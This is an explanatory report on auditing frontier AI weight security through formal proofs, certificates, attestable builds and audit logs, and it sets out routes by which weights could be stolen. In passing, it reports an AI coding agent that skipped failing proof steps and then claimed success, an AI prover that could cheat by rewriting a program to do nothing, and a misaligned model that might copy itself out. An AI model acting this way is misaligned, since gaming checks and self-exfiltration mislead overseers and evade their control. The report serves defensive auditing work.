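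The difference comes largely from scope. A SOC 2 report covers the system that management describes, usually a service that customers buy. If a developer's report covers its chat service, the auditor tests who can read customers' conversations, whether former employees lose their access, and how engineers approve changes. Some of these controls also protect the weights, since the same employees may use the same passwords to access both the service and the weights.

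But the developer's next model, still in training, may be on a separate research cluster that the description leaves out. The developer could pass every test even if hundreds of researchers could copy that model. Brundage and colleagues call this a "boundary mismatch", in which a company secures its product well but leaves its weights or training systems exposed.

An audit can cover a service without covering its models, as AWS's 2024 SOC 3 report does with Amazon Bedrock. A FedRAMP certification likewise covers only a specific cloud product, so an agency could buy a certified chat service without learning anything about the developer's research cluster.

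A weight-security audit would have to start by tracing every copy of the weights. A developer may have saved versions from different stages of training, internal research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and copies in data centers that a customer controls. An audit of the public service covers only one of the five settings in which RAND considers weight protection; the others are training, research, internal use, and another organization's premises.

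The auditor would then ask who can read the raw weights rather than only query the model, what software can run alongside the weights, and how quickly data can leave the system. These questions rarely matter to a customer who wants to know whether their conversations are private, so conventional auditors have little reason to ask them.

Developers' own safety frameworks address weight security more directly. These published policies set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous. According to Brundage and colleagues, the policies of leading companies fully include information security. In 2024, RAND found that such policies often named the attackers to defend against but did not yet contain concrete plans.

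Some later commitments were more specific. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had limited outbound bandwidth and required two people to authorize access to weights. An auditor could test both claims, which until then rest on the company's own account.

Most published outside reviews have concerned risks other than weight security. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR could read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document and tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

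The same arrangement would suit weight security, where a full public report could help thieves. No developer appears to have published a comparable outside review of its weight protection. Companies may well commission such reviews privately, but customers and governments can't rely on them without seeing the reviewers' opinions.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for model providers call for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. Under the guidelines, assessors should be independent of the teams that build and run the system, but they could be the company's own internal auditors.

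### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI now often cover weight security, but few require anyone outside the developer to check it. The table shows the legal position as of early December 2026.

| Rule or commitment | Status | Is weight security in scope? | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Yes | External evaluations of models, if qualified assessors are available |
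| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, in the developer's published framework | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, in the developer's published framework | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Probably | Required every year from 2028 |
| White House commitments | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Not settled | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

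Brundage and colleagues classify information security as "fully included" in the EU code and in the California and New York laws. The EU code's safety and security chapter calls for developers to protect models against theft and to state which attackers their defenses are meant to stop, much as RAND's levels do. A developer that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The code's requirement for external evaluation mainly concerns how models behave, so it would not necessarily lead to an audit of weight security.

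SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The law does not set a minimum level of protection. Weight theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have a model stolen without having to report it on that ground.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

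Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes Illinois's SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, so weight security is probably in scope. If auditors only have to check whether a developer follows its own framework, a company that promised little could pass easily, while one that promised strict limits on outbound data would have to show that the limits work.

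The White House commitments will bring in auditors sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors without knowing whether those standards will cover model weights.

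## Which claims about model weights could a proof support?

Proofs are best suited to claims about access rules and network settings, because software can translate those directly into logic. Proofs can also support a claim about isolation on some servers, but they add little to a claim about how fast data can leave a building.

Imagine a developer whose newest model takes up 2 terabytes. The developer keeps the weights in a storage bucket on a commercial cloud and copies them to rented machines, which either train the model or serve it (run it to answer requests). Management makes four claims to an auditor:

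- Only the training and serving roles can read the stored weights. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.)
- No network path leads from the weight store to the internet.
- No other virtual machine can read the memory of those that hold weights.
- Outbound traffic cannot exceed 10 megabits per second.

| Claim | Exact property | Method that could prove it | Main assumptions | Other evidence needed |
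|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No request to read a weight file succeeds unless it comes from the training or serving role | SMT solver on the access policies, as in Zelkova | The cloud applies policies as the solver interprets them; the check includes every relevant policy | Who can take on the roles, who can change the policies, where copies are |
| Network | Every chain of permitted connections from a weight machine to the internet passes through an approved exit | Logical analysis of the network configuration, as in Tiros | The configuration is complete; the model of the network is accurate | Physical links outside the configuration; what the exits let through |
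| Isolation | What one virtual machine can observe does not depend on another's private data, apart from listed exceptions | Theorem proving on the isolation software, as for the Nitro Isolation Engine | The processor, compiler and attached devices behave as modeled | Which software each server runs; precautions against side channels |
| Traffic cap | In any *t* seconds, at most *b* + 10,000,000 × *t* bits leave, where *b* is a small allowance for bursts | Proof about the rate limiter's code or circuit design | The device matches its design; all outbound traffic passes through it | Inspection of cables and devices, speed tests, records of drives leaving the site |

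### Two roles, 340 people

For the access claim, the solver looks for a request *r* that makes this formula true:

Allowed(*r*) and ReadsWeights(*r*) and not (Training(*r*) or Serving(*r*))

Suppose the check finds such a request from a backup role, which an engineer once allowed to read every bucket in the account. The developer removes that permission and reruns the check, which now shows that no such request exists. If the account had 500 roles, an auditor who examined 25 at random would have had a 95 percent chance of missing the faulty one.

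The claim is now true, but many more people may be able to read the weights than the handful of trusted people most readers would picture. The policy on who may take on each role might admit all 300 members of the research group to the training role and another 40 engineers to the serving role, for a total of 340.

The auditor can have software check that too. For every person *p*, the property is:

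If CanTakeOn(*p*, Training) or CanTakeOn(*p*, Serving), then Approved(*p*)

The check has to follow chains of roles, because an engineer with no direct access may be able to take on a deployment role, which can take on the training role. The software keeps adding roles until it finds no new ones, and the auditor compares the resulting names with the list of people the developer meant to approve.

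Even that list omits people who can get at the weights without taking on the role themselves. A researcher who can submit a training job could write one that copies the weights elsewhere. The job needs permission to read the weights to train the model, so the read policy cannot block dishonest jobs without also blocking honest ones.

Thiergart and colleagues address this problem by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, including at least one custodian with the highest level of vetting. A proof could show that the approval software never releases weights without approvals from two different accounts, but not that two people were using those accounts or that the second person understood what they were approving.

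The policy can also change. An administrator could give a new role access, copy the weights, and remove the role an hour later. Running the solver before every change would catch this, unless the administrator can switch off the check. The auditor therefore needs to know who can edit the policies and who controls the check, and to review the record of changes for the whole audit period.

Copies are probably the hardest part of the access claim. The solver checks only the bucket it is given, so it misses copies in a test account or on a researcher's disk. Encryption helps if a copy stays encrypted, because reading it then requires permission to use the key. The auditor can run the same query on the key's policy. But any job that can decrypt the weights can also save an unencrypted copy.

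Billing records might reveal a forgotten account, but they are unlikely to reveal one extra copy of the weights in a known account. If the developer stores 50 petabytes, a 2-terabyte copy accounts for 0.004 percent of the bill.

A more informative claim would name the accounts, people and programs: "Throughout the year, only these 23 people and four approved programs could read weight files in these two accounts." A solver could do much of the checking needed to support this claim, and a reader could see what the claim leaves out.

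### Every way out

Whether the network claim is true depends on what "weight store" means. Amazon's storage service normally accepts requests at public internet addresses, and the access policy blocks unauthorized ones. If the weights are in an ordinary bucket, the claim is false as worded. The developer may mean that the policy denies every request from outside its private network, which an SMT solver can check.

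The auditor can use an analysis of the network configuration to check whether the machines that load the weights can reach an outside address, either directly or through other machines. Suppose they can send records to a logging server, and the logging server can upload reports to an outside monitoring company. A thief who controls the logging server can get the weights out in two steps, even though the machines that load them have no direct connection to the outside.

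The query should therefore cover chains of any length. If Link(*x*, *y*) means that *x* may open a connection to *y*, the software looks for machines *x*₁ to *xₙ* such that:

Link(weights, *x*₁) and Link(*x*₁, *x*₂) and … and Link(*xₙ*, internet)

A system that serves customers will always have such a chain, because its answers have to reach them. The developer can name an approved exit, such as a gateway that passes on answers, then delete it from the map and run the query again. If no chain remains, every configured route to the internet passes through the gateway. In this example, the logging server still provides a route, so the developer has to close or justify that route.

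The analysis cannot detect an unrecorded modem plugged into a server. It also does not show what the gateway lets through, which depends on the gateway's program.

### The neighbors on the server

A proof of the isolation claim would be the most impressive and, for now, the hardest to use. AWS has not said publicly that any of its accelerator servers run the Nitro Isolation Engine. The engine's handling of attached devices is also still unproved, and weights in use are mostly in the memory of such devices.

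A large training job usually takes up whole servers. If the developer rents the entire machine, no other customer's virtual machine shares it, and the rental records establish much of the claim with less work than a formal proof would take.

The cloud provider's own staff are a separate concern. AWS says that its operators have, by design, no mechanism for accessing data that customers send to an accelerator, and its service terms include the restrictions on operators. Wilson likewise describes keeping weights from operators as a requirement for running models. If AWS's claims about its design were wrong and someone stole the weights, the developer might have a legal claim under the contract, but a legal claim would not recover the weights.

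An auditor should also check what a theorem means by "isolation". In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved properties of xv6, a small operating system from MIT. One result, which they call process isolation, is that no user program can corrupt the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A claim about stolen weights depends on a different property, that one program cannot leak data to another, which they say clearly they have not proved.

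### Eighteen and a half days

The traffic cap is meant to make theft slow even if every other defense fails. Two terabytes is 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 megabits per second:

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 18.5 days

That figure assumes that the thief takes the full file through one link. Ordinary compression might not save much, but a thief can also round the weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size while leaving a model that usually works nearly as well. Using more links also shortens the transfer.

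| What leaves | One link | Four links |
|---|---|---|
| 2-terabyte model | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| The same model at a quarter of the size | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 200-gigabyte model | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| The smaller model at a quarter of the size | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |

So "we cap outbound traffic" means little without the size of the smallest useful copy and the total capacity of all the links.

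The cap works best with monitoring, because a thief who fills the link for 18 days will crowd out legitimate traffic, and someone should notice. Hiding the weights in 1 percent of the traffic would take about five years, by which time the model would probably be worth very little.

The limit must also allow the system's legitimate output, and Thiergart and colleagues' draft calls for other controls where the necessary outputs are not much smaller than the weights. Language models produce text in tokens, short pieces that average roughly four bytes in English, so 10 megabits per second carries about 310,000 tokens per second. That might be plenty for an internal research system, which is the draft's main concern. A public service that sends 50 tokens per second to each of a million people needs 1.6 gigabits per second, at which the full 2 terabytes could leave in under three hours.

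The draft suggests ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's working notes from its answers before sending them. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. A pocket-sized drive can carry as much as the capped link sends in 18.5 days, so the auditor has to check how the developer controls drives as well as cables.

A proof could show that the rate limiter's logic never lets data through faster than the limit. The proof would be fairly small, since the limiter only has to count bits and wait. But the more likely failures are a second cable that bypasses the limiter, a device that differs from the approved design, or an installer who set the limit to 100 instead of 10. An auditor can look for these by tracing every cable, examining the device and trying to send data too fast. For a device this simple, the inspection and speed test provide most of the evidence, and the proof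 mainly rules out unusual cases that the test did not try.

### What true proofs would miss

Suppose the auditor confirms all four claims. A thief could still get the weights, or something close to them, in several ways:

- Bribed or coerced staff can copy weights that they have permission to read. Every request they make satisfies the policy.
- A thief with stolen credentials can make the same requests. A solver could prove that no request succeeds without a hardware security key, but not that the right person is holding the key.
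- Someone with physical access can attack the accelerator itself, where the weights have to be unencrypted during computation.
- Side channels, such as timing, power use or radio emissions, can reveal data through effects that the mathematical model leaves out.
- Faulty or malicious accelerator firmware, the chip's built-in software, can expose weights after the access check has passed. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism.
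- A customer can collect the model's outputs and use them to train an imitation. The imitation may be worse than the original, but the thief never touches the weight files. A 10-megabit link can carry about 27 billion tokens a day, so a cap that slows the theft of weights may do very little here.
- The model may try to copy itself out. The draft treats a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to it.

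More proofs could reduce some of these risks. For example, engineers could verify parts of the firmware, or prove that cryptographic code takes the same time whatever key it uses. But proofs can't do much about bribery, coercion or a well-hidden change to a chip. Those risks require vetting, monitoring, physical inspection and penetration testing.

### Is this the easier part?

A skeptic could fairly say that proofs cover the easier part of the problem, since the provable claims mostly concern rules that good engineers should get right anyway, and the most capable attackers can go around those rules. Galois, a formal verification company, makes the case for proofs in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, arguing that if AI can automate them, security may no longer depend on a race to patch each new vulnerability.

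How much a proof protects the weights depends largely on the attacker. An amateur who scans the internet for open buckets has no other plan, so if the bucket is proven closed, the attack fails. An intelligence agency can choose between methods. If bribery has a 30 percent chance of success and exploiting a configuration error has a 10 percent chance, the agency will choose bribery, and fixing the error leaves its chance of success at 30 percent.

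Still, forcing an attacker to use bribery has some value, because recruiting an employee takes time and risks exposure, while thousands of people can probe a network repeatedly from home. Proofs therefore help most against remote attackers with limited resources, and least against governments and insiders.

Completeness is a stronger reason than time savings to think that proofs free auditors for harder work. Once a solver has checked all 500 roles, the auditor no longer has to wonder whether the sample missed one, and can concentrate on who uses the two permitted roles. One developer estimated that the type checker saved each AWS team only a few hours a year, which would not leave much time for investigating insiders.

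Proving the access and network claims would take little money away from other security work, because existing tools cost little to run compared with a serious audit. A proof about isolation software has traditionally been far more expensive, and a developer that paid for one might have less to spend on vetting or inspections.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI is quickly reducing the labor these proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). By comparison, the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years to verify.

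The project saved effort by avoiding new specifications. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned these tests into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and its test into one program, with added checks that turn invalid memory access into a crash.
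2. Software generates a specification that the program will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched program.

An AI system could cheat at the last step by rewriting the program to do nothing, so it never crashes. The project penalized patches to discourage this, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

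The results cover 239 tests. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including an overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Because Rocq checks the proofs, a person has to read only the theorem.

The theorem is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. It covers single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file and run on a modeled RISC-V processor with a modeled version of Linux. It excludes hardware faults. A 2-terabyte file of model weights is 31,250 times larger than the 64-megabyte limit. Engineers can raise the limit, but they then need a new proof.

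Each theorem also covers only the way its test uses the library. Lim and colleagues constructed an example with a library that reads data in chunks. The test opens a stream of any length up to the limit, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof succeeds. But if a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the library copies the remaining 24 and then 16 bytes from whatever lies next in memory, when it should stop at the end of the stream. The proof is correct, but the library could leak a secret to any program that reads twice.

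Lim and colleagues propose broader tests that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. They expect the proofs to be harder because Claude or another prover would have to reason about sequences of any length.

In a weight-security audit, these proofs could support a claim that a particular program will not crash or misuse memory when it receives a malicious file. This is useful because attackers often break into servers through such errors. The proofs are not evidence about who can read the weights, because a program that sent the weights to anyone who asked and then exited normally would still satisfy the theorem.

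Other work from 2026 suggests that some of the technical limits won't last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a processor design much more common in servers than RISC-V. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions spent five weeks directing AI agents through a set of linked proofs, from application code down to a processor design sent for manufacture.

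The xv6 project is closer to what isolation software would need. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to write the proofs and took 102 days to verify a 6,657-line kernel that runs on several processor cores at once. Their model includes a disk controller that reads and writes memory directly. Formal methods could therefore cover the device operations missing from AWS's proofs, although an AI accelerator is much more complicated than a disk controller.

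They also found a bug in the standard RISC-V model that their proof relied on. An auditor should conclude that even a careful description of the hardware can be wrong, and that making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions any safer.

People still have to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the specifications, and their instructions to the agents totaled about three times the length of their paper. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modeling are now the bottleneck.

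The developer in this example could sensibly turn next to the gateway that passes on the model's answers, because it could be a small program and every approved route to the internet goes through it. Proving that the gateway never crashes might take weeks or less. The claim that it never lets weights out is harder even to state, because a thief could encode them in answers that look ordinary. The developer could instead prove that the gateway enforces narrower limits, such as a maximum length for each answer and a maximum total for each customer. The auditor would then have to judge whether those limits are low enough.

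## How could an auditor check a proof about confidential systems?

Suppose the developer has proved that its gateway enforces those limits and offers the proof to an auditor. The auditor must check that the proof is valid, that it concerns the program now running, and that it still holds after the latest change. The developer does not want to publish the gateway's source code or a map of its network, because either could help a thief plan an attack.

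### Four ways to look at a proof

| Method | What the auditor learns | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's summary | What the developer claims to have proved | Everything |
| Watch a run | A program on the developer's computer reports success | That it is the real checker, working on the real files |
| Rerun the check on the developer's premises | The auditor's own checker accepts the proof | The checker, and that the files match the live system |
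| Rerun it elsewhere on released files | The same, and other people can repeat it | The same, but more people can look for mistakes |

An auditor given only a summary of a proof cannot check whether the summary is accurate. Watching the checker run adds less assurance than it seems to, because a checker that had been altered, deliberately or by accident, could also report success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a test in which swapping a few commands made a formally verified checker print "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The verification had covered the checker's logic but not the commands that reported the verdict.

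Rerunning the check on site removes most of this doubt. The auditor brings a computer with a clean copy of the proof assistant, loads the developer's files, runs the check, and erases the files before leaving. Even a proof as long as the one for AWS's isolation engine takes about half an hour to check, so the auditor could spend most of the visit reading the specification. The auditor keeps the result and a digest of each file, which is a short number computed from the file's contents. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest.

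Releasing the files, as AWS plans to do for its isolation engine, lets people the developer isn't paying spend as long as they need checking whether the specification is too weak. It gives no stronger mathematical evidence than an on-site rerun. An AI developer could release the files for a small component such as the gateway, and keep its access policies and network map for on-site checks.

### Why checking costs so little

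Finding a proof takes a search, often a very long one. Checking a finished proof only means following its steps. Philipp gives a small example with two unknowns, *x* and *y*, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four conditions. If *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* to be true and condition 2 would require *y* to be false, so *x* must be true. But if *x* is true, condition 3 requires *y* to be true and condition 4 requires *y* to be false.

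A reader could try all four combinations of two unknowns, but 300 unknowns have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, and a solver may have to explore many dead ends before it finds a contradiction. It can then list which conditions it used at each step. A checker that reads this list doesn't have to search, so it can be a short, simple program.

In a proof assistant, the kernel checks each proof. Because only the kernel can create theorems, the auditor doesn't have to trust the engineer, AI model or search tool that found the proof. This matters more as AI systems write proofs too long for anyone to read. For some proof assistants, including Lean, an auditor can also recheck a proof with a second program that other people wrote.

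The kernel does not stop people from leaving out steps. Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, and Verus lets them assume a statement without proving it. Philipp cites an industrial report of an AI coding agent that used an assumption to get past failing proof steps and then reported success.

To guard against this, Philipp keeps a "trust manifest" with each piece of verified software. It lists every skipped proof step and every unverified component the result depends on, with a reason for each. A tool compares the skipped steps in the code with the list and fails if they differ. An auditor could ask for such a list and search the files independently. Relying on the developer's own tool would be risky, because Philipp's deliberate attacks exposed six gaps in the tools that enforced the process. The gaps were later fixed, and the verified checkers stopped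 every attack.

### When the solver finds nothing

If an SMT solver finds a forbidden request, the auditor can try it on the real system, but the auditor can't check a report that no such request exists in this way.

The auditor then depends on a very large program. The solver cvc5 has 300,000 lines of code and z3, another solver, has 500,000 (Barrett 2023, *Proof Certificates in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*). Solvers disagree at the field's competition every year, so some of their answers must be wrong. Philipp found that four solvers, including z3, wrongly reported that a problem had no solution. A solver that made this mistake in an access check would report that a company's weights were closed to outsiders when they were open.

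A solver can produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. Barrett describes two checkers, of about 7,500 and 12,000 lines of code. AWS already relies heavily on cvc5, a solver that can produce certificates, according to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

Some kinds of reasoning are harder to certify than others. In 2023 Barrett listed reasoning about strings of text as an open problem, and access policies consist largely of text, such as file names and wildcards. Philipp has since certified all 3,726 solver answers in one set of verified programs, but these answers concerned Rust code, not access policies. So an auditor should ask whether the developer's policy tool can produce a certificate for the exact query.

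If no certificate is available, the auditor can run the query on two solvers with separate code and accept the result only if neither finds a forbidden request. This is stricter than Zelkova's practice of taking the first answer, which suits a service that has to respond quickly. Two solvers could still make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a certificate.

Even a valid certificate shows only that a formula has no solution, and the formula might not mean the same as the policy. Philipp found a solver whose certificates were valid but for a different problem from the one it was given. AWS has addressed the translation from policy to formula for Cedar, its open-source language for writing access rules in applications. According to AWS's open-source blog, the program that does the translation comes with a Lean proof that it is faithful. If the developer wrote the gateway's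 access rules in Cedar, an auditor could repeat the analysis with public tools.

### From source code to the running program

Rerunning the proof on site might show that the gateway's source code meets its specification. But the live machine runs a compiled program, which somebody could have altered during or after compilation. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders didn't change the company's stored source code, but added a backdoor on the server that compiled it. A proof about the stored code would still have been correct, even though customers installed software containing the backdoor.

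The most direct defense is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. The auditor compiles the code again and compares the new program's digest with the original's. Remote attestation then shows whether the live machine loaded that program.

Reproducible builds take a lot of work, because compilers often insert details such as the date or the folder name. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image, according to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025). Builds for AWS's Nitro Enclaves, protected virtual machines that support remote attestation, have the same problem. The prototype in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) needed a replacement for AWS's standard build tool before the same source code reliably gave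 the same fingerprint.

Hugenroth and colleagues instead propose an attestable build, in which the compiler runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot tamper with and that can sign statements about the software inside it. A small supervising program records the digest of the source code before compilation and keeps the compiler in a sandbox, so that a malicious build script cannot change the record. When the compiler finishes, the hardware signs a statement containing the digests of the source code and the compiled program, along with the fingerprint of the build system. The statement also goes into a public log that nobody can edit undetected.

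Using a TEE slows builds modestly. Eleven programs, including the Linux kernel, took 1 hour 34 minutes to build instead of 1 hour 22 minutes, plus about 42 seconds each time to start the TEE. A stronger sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes.

Reproducible builds require less trust, because anyone with the source code can repeat them on a computer of their choice. A customer or government agency that is not allowed to see the code cannot do this, but an attestable build gives them evidence they can check. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores a third approach, which replaces the trusted hardware with a cryptographic proof. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, considers such proofs impractical for heavy work like a full software build, because more complex computations take more resources to prove.

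### Attesting a property

A digest identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. Imamura credits this observation to Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, who argued in 2004 that remote attestation should certify a machine's properties. In the schemes that followed, somebody still had to inspect the software and sign a credential. Like an audit opinion, the credential proved that the inspector had signed it, but not that the inspector had examined the software.

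Proof-carrying code, which dates from 1997, needs no inspector. The supplier attaches a proof to the program, and the recipient checks it before running the program. But the recipient must have the program, so this doesn't help a developer that wants to keep its code secret.

*Sealed Computation* (Abdullah, Freiling and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that keeps the human auditor but depends less on the auditor's honesty. The auditor examines both the confidential software and the protected hardware before the software is loaded into the hardware, and nobody can change it afterwards. The customer is safe if either the auditor is honest or the software and hardware suppliers both are.

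In Imamura's attestable audit, a program inspects the source code. The developer loads the code into a TEE, where the program runs the agreed checks, such as a bug finder or a proof checker. The hardware then signs the result together with a digest of the source. If the checks include a formal proof, the developer can supply the proof privately but must publish the theorem and its axioms, because otherwise readers can't tell what the accepted proof shows.

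The attestable audit connects source code to a verdict, and the attestable build connects source code to a program. The shared source digest joins them:

- **Build certificate:** source digest, digest of the build settings, fingerprint of the finished program.
- **Audit certificate:** source digest, digest of the build settings, digest of any private proof, the audit's rules, verdict.
- **Live machine:** fingerprint of the running program.

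The full protocol has seven steps. The "verifier" is whoever wants the assurance, such as the auditor or a customer.

1. The developer puts the source code through the attestable build and the attestable audit, and receives a certificate from each.
2. The developer installs the finished program on the live machine.
3. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The live machine proves its fingerprint to the verifier by ordinary remote attestation.
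5. The verifier checks the signature on the build certificate, and confirms that it came from the published version of the build system.
6. The verifier does the same for the audit certificate and the published version of the audit program.
7. The verifier confirms that both certificates contain the same source digest and build settings, and that the fingerprint in the build certificate matches the live machine's.

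If the developer audited a clean version of the gateway but installed a different one, step 7 would fail. The verifier never sees the source code or the compiled program.

### A prototype without a proof checker

Imamura has built only part of this so far. The prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax, and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, inside a TEE on an Intel processor. It then produces a signed certificate with the results. It does not run a proof checker or connect the certificate to a build, and Imamura reports no measurements of time or cost.

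The best available cost figures come from a similarly named project, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which ran safety tests on a small language model inside Nitro Enclaves and published signed results. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave cost more than the ordinary processor mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The graphics processor's lower cost matters a lot for testing AI models but very little for checking proofs, which normally runs on ordinary processors. Few developers would notice if a TEE doubled the cost of a half-hour proof check.

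Trust is a more serious problem than cost, because the developer chooses which certificates to show and could run many audits but disclose only the favorable ones. Imamura argues that verifiers should specify in advance which checks they require. For the gateway, an auditor would name the theorem and the version of the proof checker before the developer runs anything.

The verifier also has to trust the tools inside the TEE. A compiler with a backdoor would produce a valid certificate for a bad program. Imamura therefore requires the build system and audit program to be open to public inspection, even though the code they process is secret.

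Trust in the chip maker is harder to avoid. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on chips from several makers, so that the result is sound if at least one maker is honest. When the code is confidential, however, each additional chip is another place from which the developer's secrets could leak, as Schnabl and colleagues point out for their own system.

The most immediate threat is a physical attack such as TEE.fail, which Imamura cites. It extracts the signing keys of current TEEs by tapping a computer's memory connections, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge certificates. A developer that ran the audit on its own hardware would have the motive and the access to do this, so Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider.

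Neutral hosts may be scarce in this industry. A cloud provider that owns a large stake in the developer, or trains competing models, would have an interest in the result. The check is also circular if the claim concerns the cloud provider hosting it. Nitro Enclaves depend on AWS's hypervisor, so a customer who used them to check AWS's isolation proof would have to trust the same hypervisor the proof is about.

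An auditor who can visit the developer doesn't need an attestable audit to check a proof. Rerunning the check on site is simpler, uses existing tools, and lets the auditor ask questions. Attestable audits would be more useful for customers and governments that cannot visit, or for repeating a check hundreds of times a year.

### Policies outside the machine

Remote attestation links the gateway's proof to the live machine, but it mostly covers the machine's state at startup. Hugenroth and colleagues note that the hardware gives no guarantee about what happens inside the TEE afterwards. Imamura adds that if a program loads a shared library from the machine it runs on, someone could replace that library without changing the program's fingerprint.

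Most of the access and network claims depend on settings outside the attested machine. The cloud provider stores both the policy that controls who can read the weights and the firewall rules that send traffic through the gateway. If an administrator opened a second route to the internet, the weights could leave through it, even though the gateway's fingerprint would be unchanged and its proof would still be correct.

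The simplest solution is for the auditor to get the settings directly from the cloud provider. With a read-only account, the auditor can download the live policies, compute their digests, and run a solver on the policies. This prevents the developer from substituting a cleaner version, but the auditor still has to trust the data the provider returns and find every relevant account.

Outsiders without such an account could use a method that Lorünser, Bastos Rodriguez and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Towards a New Paradigm for Privacy and Security in Cloud Services*. An auditor would examine a cloud's layout and sign an encoded map of it. The provider could then use cryptography to prove to each customer that the mapped layout keeps customers apart, without revealing the map. The proof would be reliable only if the map were accurate, and the map becomes outdated as soon as someone adds a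 connection.

A more continuous record is also possible. In *Advocate*, Werner, Masoudi and colleagues (2024) built software that monitors which programs a company installs on a group of servers, signs a record of each one, and stores the records where nobody can alter them unnoticed. It can also publish a summary without revealing the confidential details. But it assumes that the servers are already well secured, because an administrator who can install a program unobserved can keep it out of the record.

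### Keeping the result current

A claim about a whole year needs a rerun at every change, as at AWS, and a log that ties each result to an exact version and time. A few days of such a log for the weight store might look like this:

| Time | Policy digest | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 09:14 | 7c1e… | Engineer edits the serving role | No forbidden request |
| March 3, 16:40 | a902… | Engineer adds a backup role | Forbidden request found; change blocked |
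| March 9, 02:10 | 5d3b… | Manager overrides the check during an outage | Not checked |
| March 9, 08:25 | 7c1e… | Engineer restores the earlier policy | No forbidden request |

The third row matters most to the auditor because it shows that an unchecked policy was in force for 6 hours and 15 minutes. A report on March 10 that "all current policies pass" would be true but would omit this.

An auditor can often make up a missed policy check later. The solver's answer depends on the text of the policy, not on when the solver runs, so an auditor who has the old version can check it months afterward. If the overnight policy turns out to have been safe, the gap did no harm. If it let outsiders read the weights, the auditor can search the access records for those six hours. Conventional evidence seldom allows a late check, since nobody can go back and observe whether a guard was at the door on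 a past date.

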